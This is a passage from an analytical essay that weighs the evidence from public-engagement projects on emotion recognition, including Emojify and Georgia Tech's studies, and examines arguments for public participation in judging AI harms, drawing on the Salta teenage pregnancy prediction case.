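Emojify had 15,207 unique visits during the four-week experiment, and the total had risen to more than 40,000 by the time Nesta reported, after coverage in countries including Brazil, Israel, Japan and India. The team had expected far fewer. Even if Dovetail received the maximum grant, the funders paid less than 80 pence a visit, which is cheap for a subject few people had heard of. But not every visitor plays a game or answers a question, and Nesta doesn't report how many did.

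According to Nesta, most of the people who gave feedback "remained sceptical about ERT systems as a result of taking part". The wording is not quite consistent, because "remained" implies that they had doubts before the games, while "as a result" implies that the games caused them. The feedback can't show which is true, since people were questioned only after the games and Nesta reports no earlier measurement or comparison group.

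Many visitors may well have arrived with doubts. They chose to come, often because of social media posts or news stories, some of which had already dismissed the technology. The Verge's headline referred to "the stupidity of AI emotion recognition", and TNW called the technology "bunk" in its first line. The site then presented only the case against it. Its video, as TNW quoted it, said that these systems see Black men as angrier than white men whatever their expression, which overstates what Rhue found. After the video and the games, few visitors were likely to say they found the technology useful.

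Dovetail could have tested its original question at little extra cost by asking a random half of visitors the survey questions before the games and the other half afterwards. The difference between the two groups' answers would have been a fair estimate of the games' effect, at least on the kind of person who visits such a site. A few follow-up questions a month later would have shown whether the effect lasted.

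Respondents worried most about inaccuracy and the danger of oversimplifying human emotions. These are also the lessons of the two games, so the answers may show little more than that players understood them. Neither game lets players experience a system correctly detecting something they wanted to hide, which is the situation behind Hagerty's surveillance argument. People who distrust ERT only because it makes mistakes might well accept a more accurate version.

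Calling people "sceptical" also obscures how much their views depend on what emotion recognition is used for. Howell and colleagues cite a survey of more than 3,500 people, most of whom accepted the technology in advertising but not in hiring.

Nesta puts more weight on the written comments, which it calls "rich qualitative data". It reports that they confirmed the team's hypothesis that people are not easily reduced to simple data points, though it is hard to imagine comments that would have refuted this. Nesta quotes Hagerty, Albert and Rubinov but no players, and it is reporting on a project it funded. At the launch, the researchers said the answers would go into an academic paper on citizen science, but no such paper seems to have appeared. The public evidence supports Nesta's main finding, that a game can get people to think about the risks of ERT, but it is still unknown whether it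 changes their minds.

### Georgia Tech's studies

Noura Howell, a design researcher then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, also let people try the technology, but her 2024 study had far fewer participants and took much more of their time. For about a week, 22 people across the United States used a commercial system, Morphcast, on their phones. Each time, they photographed their face and surroundings and wrote down what was happening and how they felt. They then saw Morphcast's labels and rated their accuracy from 1 to 5. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each participant for about an hour and went back over their entries.

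Unlike Fake Smile, this design compares the software's label with the person's own account of an ordinary moment. It also produced more specific criticism. One participant said that feelings show on the face in an immediate reaction but not when they last. Another doubted that any face could reveal guilt, one of Morphcast's labels. A third pointed out that a pupil who looks unhappy in class may be upset about something at home, so even a correct label could mislead a teacher about the lesson. Several noticed that the system did worse in dim light or when they wore glasses, as earlier tests of such software had also found.

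The study has some of Emojify's weaknesses. Howell and colleagues say openly that they expected the labels to be wrong and designed the exercise to invite scepticism. All the participants were under 40, and they knew they were taking a picture for the software to judge, so their expressions were not entirely spontaneous. The researchers wanted to learn how people interpret the labels, and the study is better evidence of that than of Morphcast's accuracy.

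Howell also won a $656,000 grant from the US National Science Foundation to study emotion AI, the name Georgia Tech uses for ERT and related systems. Georgia Tech's *Noura Howell Receives NSF CAREER Award to Study Emotion AI* (2024) announced workshops for teenagers and young adults with Decatur Makers, a local non-profit. In 2025 two of the university's doctoral students, Xingyu Li and Alexandra Teixeira Riggs, held workshops across Atlanta. Most commercial systems are proprietary, so Li and a colleague, Zhiming Dai, built their own and trained it on a widely used collection of labelled faces. In one demonstration it scored Li's face as 82.35 per cent surprise, 11.42 per cent disgust, 6.1 per cent neutral and 0.13 per cent happy.

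Participants tried the system and answered questions about it. They then drew, or modelled in clay, the emotion AI they imagined for the future, which let them propose ideas as well as criticize. In early results that Georgia Tech published in July 2025, many participants rejected the idea that an expression alone reveals a feeling. They also noted that what counts as an appropriate expression varies with culture, age and setting. Riggs added that people in job interviews deliberately show some emotions and suppress others, which resembles what players do in Fake Smile.

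These themes match what Emojify's visitors said, but they do not confirm it independently, because the organizers in both cities were critics of the technology and asked for opinions after demonstrating its flaws. Georgia Tech did not say how many people attended, and Li and Riggs had not finished their analysis. Howell's list of publications through early 2026 includes no title about the workshops.

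## The case for public participation in judging AI harms

Visitors to Emojify could say what they thought of emotion recognition, but no company or government had to act on their answers. Hagerty wants the public to have more influence. She told Nesta that the wider problem is how to bring affected communities into the discussion "so they can have a say", because developers now frame it almost entirely by themselves. Albert said in LBC's report on the launch that the software scans people's faces while technology companies decide how to use it.

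### Why the public should decide

Hagerty makes her case across several sources, mostly articles and interviews from 2021. Engineers can measure how often a program misreads a face, but they have no special authority on whether anyone should have to live with a program that reads faces correctly. That depends on how much people value privacy compared with, say, airport security. The people in front of the cameras bear the consequences, so they should help to decide. In *AI is increasingly being used to identify emotions*, published in The Conversation, she and Albert complain that the public has hardly debated whether or how to use ERT, and call for "everyone's deliberation, input and action".

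Companies often ask users how to improve a product, but a user who dislikes it can only stop using it. Travellers screened by emotion recognition software at a border can't even do that. They can influence it only as citizens, through the rules on whether border guards may use it.

This argument shows that developers shouldn't decide alone, but not that everyone must deliberate, since parliaments routinely settle questions of value on the public's behalf. A better reason for wider participation is that affected people know things that legislators and engineers don't. For example, a participant in Howell's study pointed out that an unhappy pupil may be upset about something at home.

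In 2019 Hagerty and Rubinov focused more on who gets to design AI. They noted that visa problems kept African researchers away from conferences in Europe and North America, until one major conference chose Addis Ababa for its 2020 meeting. They wrote that "deliberation is not enough" and called for active engagement, but did not say who should turn the public's conclusions into decisions.

### Whether benefits become an excuse

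Hagerty told Tech Monitor that many powerful technologies have potentially beneficial uses. The article's example for ERT was helping autistic people in social situations. But Hagerty warned that unless people deliberate democratically about fair use, such applications become "an excuse for wider implementation".

This causal claim requires that a good use make the technology more acceptable, and that companies or governments then introduce it in places where people would otherwise have resisted. Tech Monitor's account of China describes both good and bad uses. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, found systems that watched drivers for signs of distress, and others that monitored classrooms, shopping centres and police interrogations. But Ahmed attributed companies' confidence in the technology to lax regulation and the prestige of American academic papers, and did not suggest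 that safer driving had made people more accepting of it.

The claim is more plausible when the same equipment or database can serve both purposes. An app on an autistic person's own phone doesn't require installing cameras in airports, but a government that has built a national face database for one purpose can easily search it for another.

Later in 2021 Hagerty seemed to take a harder line. When the Goethe-Institut asked whether ERT had any benefits, she answered that "we cannot begin to talk about benefits" while the technology is fundamentally flawed, discriminatory and not properly regulated. This is compatible with her earlier statement if she meant that possible benefits don't yet justify using it. Taken literally, though, her answer would prevent the deliberation she calls for. Legislators could hardly have written the EU AI Act's exceptions for medical and safety uses without discussing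 benefits. Autistic people who want such a tool are also among those affected, and should be able to say that they want it.

The scientific flaw also affects some uses more than others. A tool that predicts how most people would label an expression only needs to match human annotators' labels, which is what developers train these systems to do. It would still mislabel a polite smile as a happy one, but that may be good enough for a user who wants to know how others would see the smile.

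Hagerty's 2023 Wired article on Ukraine's war dead is a hard test of her premise, because the benefit of identifying the dead was real and urgent. The Lieber Institute's *Necrometrics and Contextualising Human Remains in Armed Conflict* explains that accounting for the dead includes restoring family connections severed by the conflict. According to Riddle's *The moral ambiguity of using new technologies in identifying the dead*, Russia was slow to collect its dead, and Ukraine sometimes used face recognition to find and notify their families. IFHV, a German institute for humanitarian law, considers the mere use of the technology compatible with respect for the dead. But that judgment does not address Hagerty's main concern, which was surveillance of the living.

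The humane use confirms her premise only if it made other uses easier. This is doubtful within Ukraine, since a country resisting an invasion hardly needs an excuse to identify enemy soldiers. It is more plausible in other countries, where Clearview can point to its humanitarian work when it seeks customers. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Facial recognition technology on the battlefield* (2023) summarizes a stronger claim in the article, that this use paves the way for lethal autonomous weapons. But such a weapon would have to recognize living people and then attack without a human decision, and identifying bodies helps develop only the first of these abilities.

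The case also shows that her remedy can be hard to apply. The people most directly affected were the soldiers' families in Russia, who could hardly have taken part in a Ukrainian debate about the software.

### Predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta

*Predictive puericulture in Argentina* (2023), which Hagerty wrote with the researcher and activist Florencia Aranda and the journalist Diego Jemio, examines a clearer example. The Plataforma Tecnológica de Intervención Social was a system meant to predict which girls would become pregnant as teenagers. Microsoft and the northern Argentine province of Salta presented it in Buenos Aires on 20 March 2018, along with plans to predict who would drop out of school.

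Few people noticed until 11 April, when Salta's governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, appeared on a popular television programme. He said the technology could identify by name and address, five or six years ahead, which girls were "86 per cent predestined to have a teenage pregnancy". That week, Argentina's Congress began hearings on whether to legalize abortion, which Urtubey opposed. The broadcast showed him on a split screen beside live footage of protesters supporting abortion rights.

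The system's data came mainly from poor districts of the city of Salta in 2016 and 2017 and covered girls and young women aged 10 to 19. It included their age, ethnicity, country of origin, disability and neighbourhood, how many people lived with them, and whether the bathroom had hot water. It also recorded whether the head of the household had dropped out of school and whether the girl was or had been pregnant. The ministry collected nothing from boys or men, and apparently nothing about contraception, sex education, abortion or sexual violence.

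In July 2018 an artificial intelligence laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires published a critique of the program. It found that the data were biased and that the developers had tested the program on data they had also used to train it, which made it look more accurate than it was. The laboratory also concluded that the data were inadequate for predicting whether a girl would become pregnant. Urtubey's claim that the program could forecast pregnancies five or six years ahead is doubtful on dates alone, because most of the data were less than three years old, too recent to check such a forecast.

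The 86 per cent figure would be misleading even if the testing had been sound. Urtubey presented it as a girl's personal risk, but developers usually report how often a program is right. If 100 of 1,000 girls will become pregnant as teenagers, and a program correctly classifies 86 per cent of them and 86 per cent of the others, it will flag 86 girls correctly and 126 wrongly. Only about 41 per cent of the girls it flags will become pregnant, and the rest will be on an official list by mistake.

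Microsoft's spokesperson had called the projects "pioneering", and Urtubey said it was good sense to use the tools available. Provincial officials said the system would help them follow individual cases and plan for problems such as child undernutrition. They also said storing the data on a server outside Argentina was legal. The World Wide Web Foundation, a non-profit that interviewed ministry staff, urged the ministry to publish a technical report, document the system's effects and explain how the model related to the causes of teenage pregnancy, but the ministry did none of this.

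Accounts differ on who was responsible. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 188* alleges that Microsoft built the algorithm and Salta's city government deployed it. Hagerty and her co-authors write that a provincial ministry deployed the system and Microsoft supplied the basic technology. If they are right, the ministry may have been more responsible than Microsoft for the faults in the data and testing.

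Feminist activists, already mobilized by the abortion debate, quickly responded with an open letter. In its title, they asked whether the system was artificial intelligence or a patriarchal *artificio*, a word that can mean a device or a trick. They argued that the system could not deal with the complex social and economic causes of teenage pregnancy. The critics Paz Peña and Joana Varon called the idea of such predictions "the perfect excuse" for opponents of abortion to declare abortion laws unnecessary.

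That excuses a policy rather than wider use of a technology, but Salta fits Hagerty's premise in the second way too. Journalists found that the province had shared the system with other Argentine provinces and with Colombia. A promised benefit helped the system spread without public debate, although nobody had properly tested it. This is better evidence for her premise than Ukraine, though it is still one case.

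### The link to eugenics

Hagerty and colleagues argue that the system was less new than its promoters claimed. In the early twentieth century, Argentine doctors and officials promoted *puericultura*, a eugenic theory of child rearing that held that children inherited their mother's physical and moral health. It relied on public health campaigns and close supervision of mothers rather than the sterilizations practised in Germany and the United States. Inspectors had already been searching crowded tenements for signs of disease, and in 1934 reformers proposed "eugenic fertility records" that would note each woman's race, colour and religion.

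In Salta, "territorial agents" visited homes, interviewed families and recorded their GPS positions. An official showed a journalist the file of a pregnant 16-year-old, which listed her medical treatments, her schooling and the water she drank. In one area where the agents collected data, most residents were Wichí, an Indigenous people who have lost land to ranching and soybean farming.

The most direct link to the older ideas is Abel Albino, a doctor whose foundation, CONIN, helped implement the system. Albino testified against legal abortion in 2018, calling Argentina "dangerously empty". His 2012 book is named after the nineteenth-century slogan "to govern is to populate". But Hagerty and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much he was personally involved in developing the system.

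The article's history offers an answer to another objection, that a program to prevent teenage pregnancies seems an odd heir to a movement that wanted more births. *Puericultura* was concerned with the supposed quality of the population as well as its size, and Albino too wanted "people of quality". The remaining similarity, close surveillance of poor mothers, cannot alone make a program eugenic, because ordinary health visitors also enter homes and keep records on mothers. The objections specific to Salta are more convincing. The ministry ignored boys and men, watched Indigenous communities that the state had long mistreated, and may have shared the data widely. In a promotional video for another project by Microsoft and CONIN, a ministry official said its data allowed work with "priests, police, teachers and tribal leaders".

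### Opponents and invited guests

Nobody asked the activists, journalists or computer scientists for their views on the Salta system. They were therefore free to ask whether it should exist, whereas a ministry that invites comments can restrict the discussion to how the system should work. But uninvited critics have no right to information. The critics in Salta had to work out what the system did from interviews and technical fragments, and the ministry was free to ignore them. The province disclosed so little that it is hard to say whether the opposition changed how officials used the system.

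Hagerty's idea of participation includes opposition to technologies. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy describes her interest in how communities "resist, refuse, and re-imagine technologies". The page for her TEDx talk, *Dangerous Data*, encourages people to report AI harms to the Algorithmic Justice League and to sign an Amnesty International petition against face recognition for mass surveillance. Signing a petition means taking a side, whereas deliberation requires people to hear arguments they may not like. Her work needs both, but she rarely distinguishes them.

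Organized critics don't necessarily speak for the people affected, either. The girls in Salta's database appear in the dispute almost entirely as records. Hagerty and colleagues rely on officials' interviews, technical reports and historical research, so their article cannot show whether any of the girls wanted help from the ministry, or on what terms.

### Objections to participation

Consultation can make a decision look democratic without giving anyone power over it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They distinguish three kinds of participation: work, such as labelling images or solving the puzzles that websites use to detect bots; consultation, which is short and occasional; and justice, which requires lasting partnerships that benefit both sides. They also note that designers have used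 participatory methods when they expected the public to resist a product. Consultation can then become an excuse for the wider deployment that Hagerty thinks deliberation will prevent.

The history of office technology supports the warning. Large US corporations widely adopted participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s, and according to *Power to the People?* (2022), it improved their products but was very unlikely to empower the people who took part. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) relates this problem to Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation", which ranks arrangements by how much power they give citizens. Emojify would rank low because it only asked for opinions.

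Hagerty can reply that she wants the public to decide whether to use a technology at all, a choice that a company running a focus group rarely offers. But that would require an institution with the power to refuse a technology, and she doesn't describe one. The partnerships that Sloane and colleagues recommend would also be hard to arrange for software that a company sells in dozens of countries, and they acknowledge that such partnerships do not scale without friction.

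Volunteers also differ from the general public. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, studied how three governments asked for comments on AI. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, or roughly one for every 50,000 Australians and one for every million Americans. The main problem is who chooses to reply rather than how few do, since a random sample of 500 people can represent a country fairly well. In Colombia, 57.5 per cent of the responses came from academia and only 4.1 per cent from civil society organizations.

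Organizers can make a group of participants more representative by drawing them at random and paying them for their time. Representativeness matters less for finding harms, because one person with an unusual experience can reveal a fault that a representative sample would miss. But that person's opinion shouldn't settle what everyone else may use.

Even a perfectly representative public might accept a system that harms a minority. Salta is among the most conservative and Catholic parts of Argentina, and its voters might well have approved the pregnancy system if asked. Hagerty would presumably answer that human rights limit what a majority may decide. Such limits protect minorities but leave the public less to deliberate about, and nothing at all if every use of ERT violates human rights, as she thinks possible. Rubinov suggested to Nesta that real-world use might have to stop "indefinitely,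 while we have a conversation about this". An indefinite pause is hard to distinguish from a ban, but it would at least keep the question open.

Some faults also take experts to find. Few members of the public would have noticed that Salta's developers had tested their program on its own training data. But journalists had already reported that the ministry had no data on boys or sexual violence when technical reviews confirmed it, and people didn't need training in statistics to see why this mattered. The critics in Salta needed both kinds of knowledge, which is consistent with Hagerty's comment to Nesta that AI ethics is no longer "only the domain of specialists", since that wording still includes specialists.

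### Whether participation changes decisions

In a recent study of official consultations by three governments, Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none had established a constructive dialogue with citizens, and that officials did not appear responsive to the comments they received. None of the governments had advertised its consultation widely. Australia went furthest beyond written comments, with a virtual town hall for 345 people and eleven smaller round tables, but it didn't disclose who attended.

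These were mostly calls for comment, which are a weaker test than a citizens' assembly whose members study a question together for several weekends. It is also hard to tell whether comments influence a decision. Anonymous commenters in the United States strongly favoured open AI models, whose inner workings anyone can download. In July 2024 the agency that had consulted them advised against restricting such models for the time being, but it might have reached the same view without the comments.

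Clear cases of public deliberation changing a government's decision about AI are hard to find. Outside pressure has a somewhat better record. Hagerty and Albert say revelations about bias led Microsoft, Amazon and IBM to halt sales of face recognition. Tech Monitor reported that amid a public backlash in China, bans on some uses, such as controlling entry to housing complexes, began to take effect. Neither change required a consultation, and the companies remained free to resume sales.
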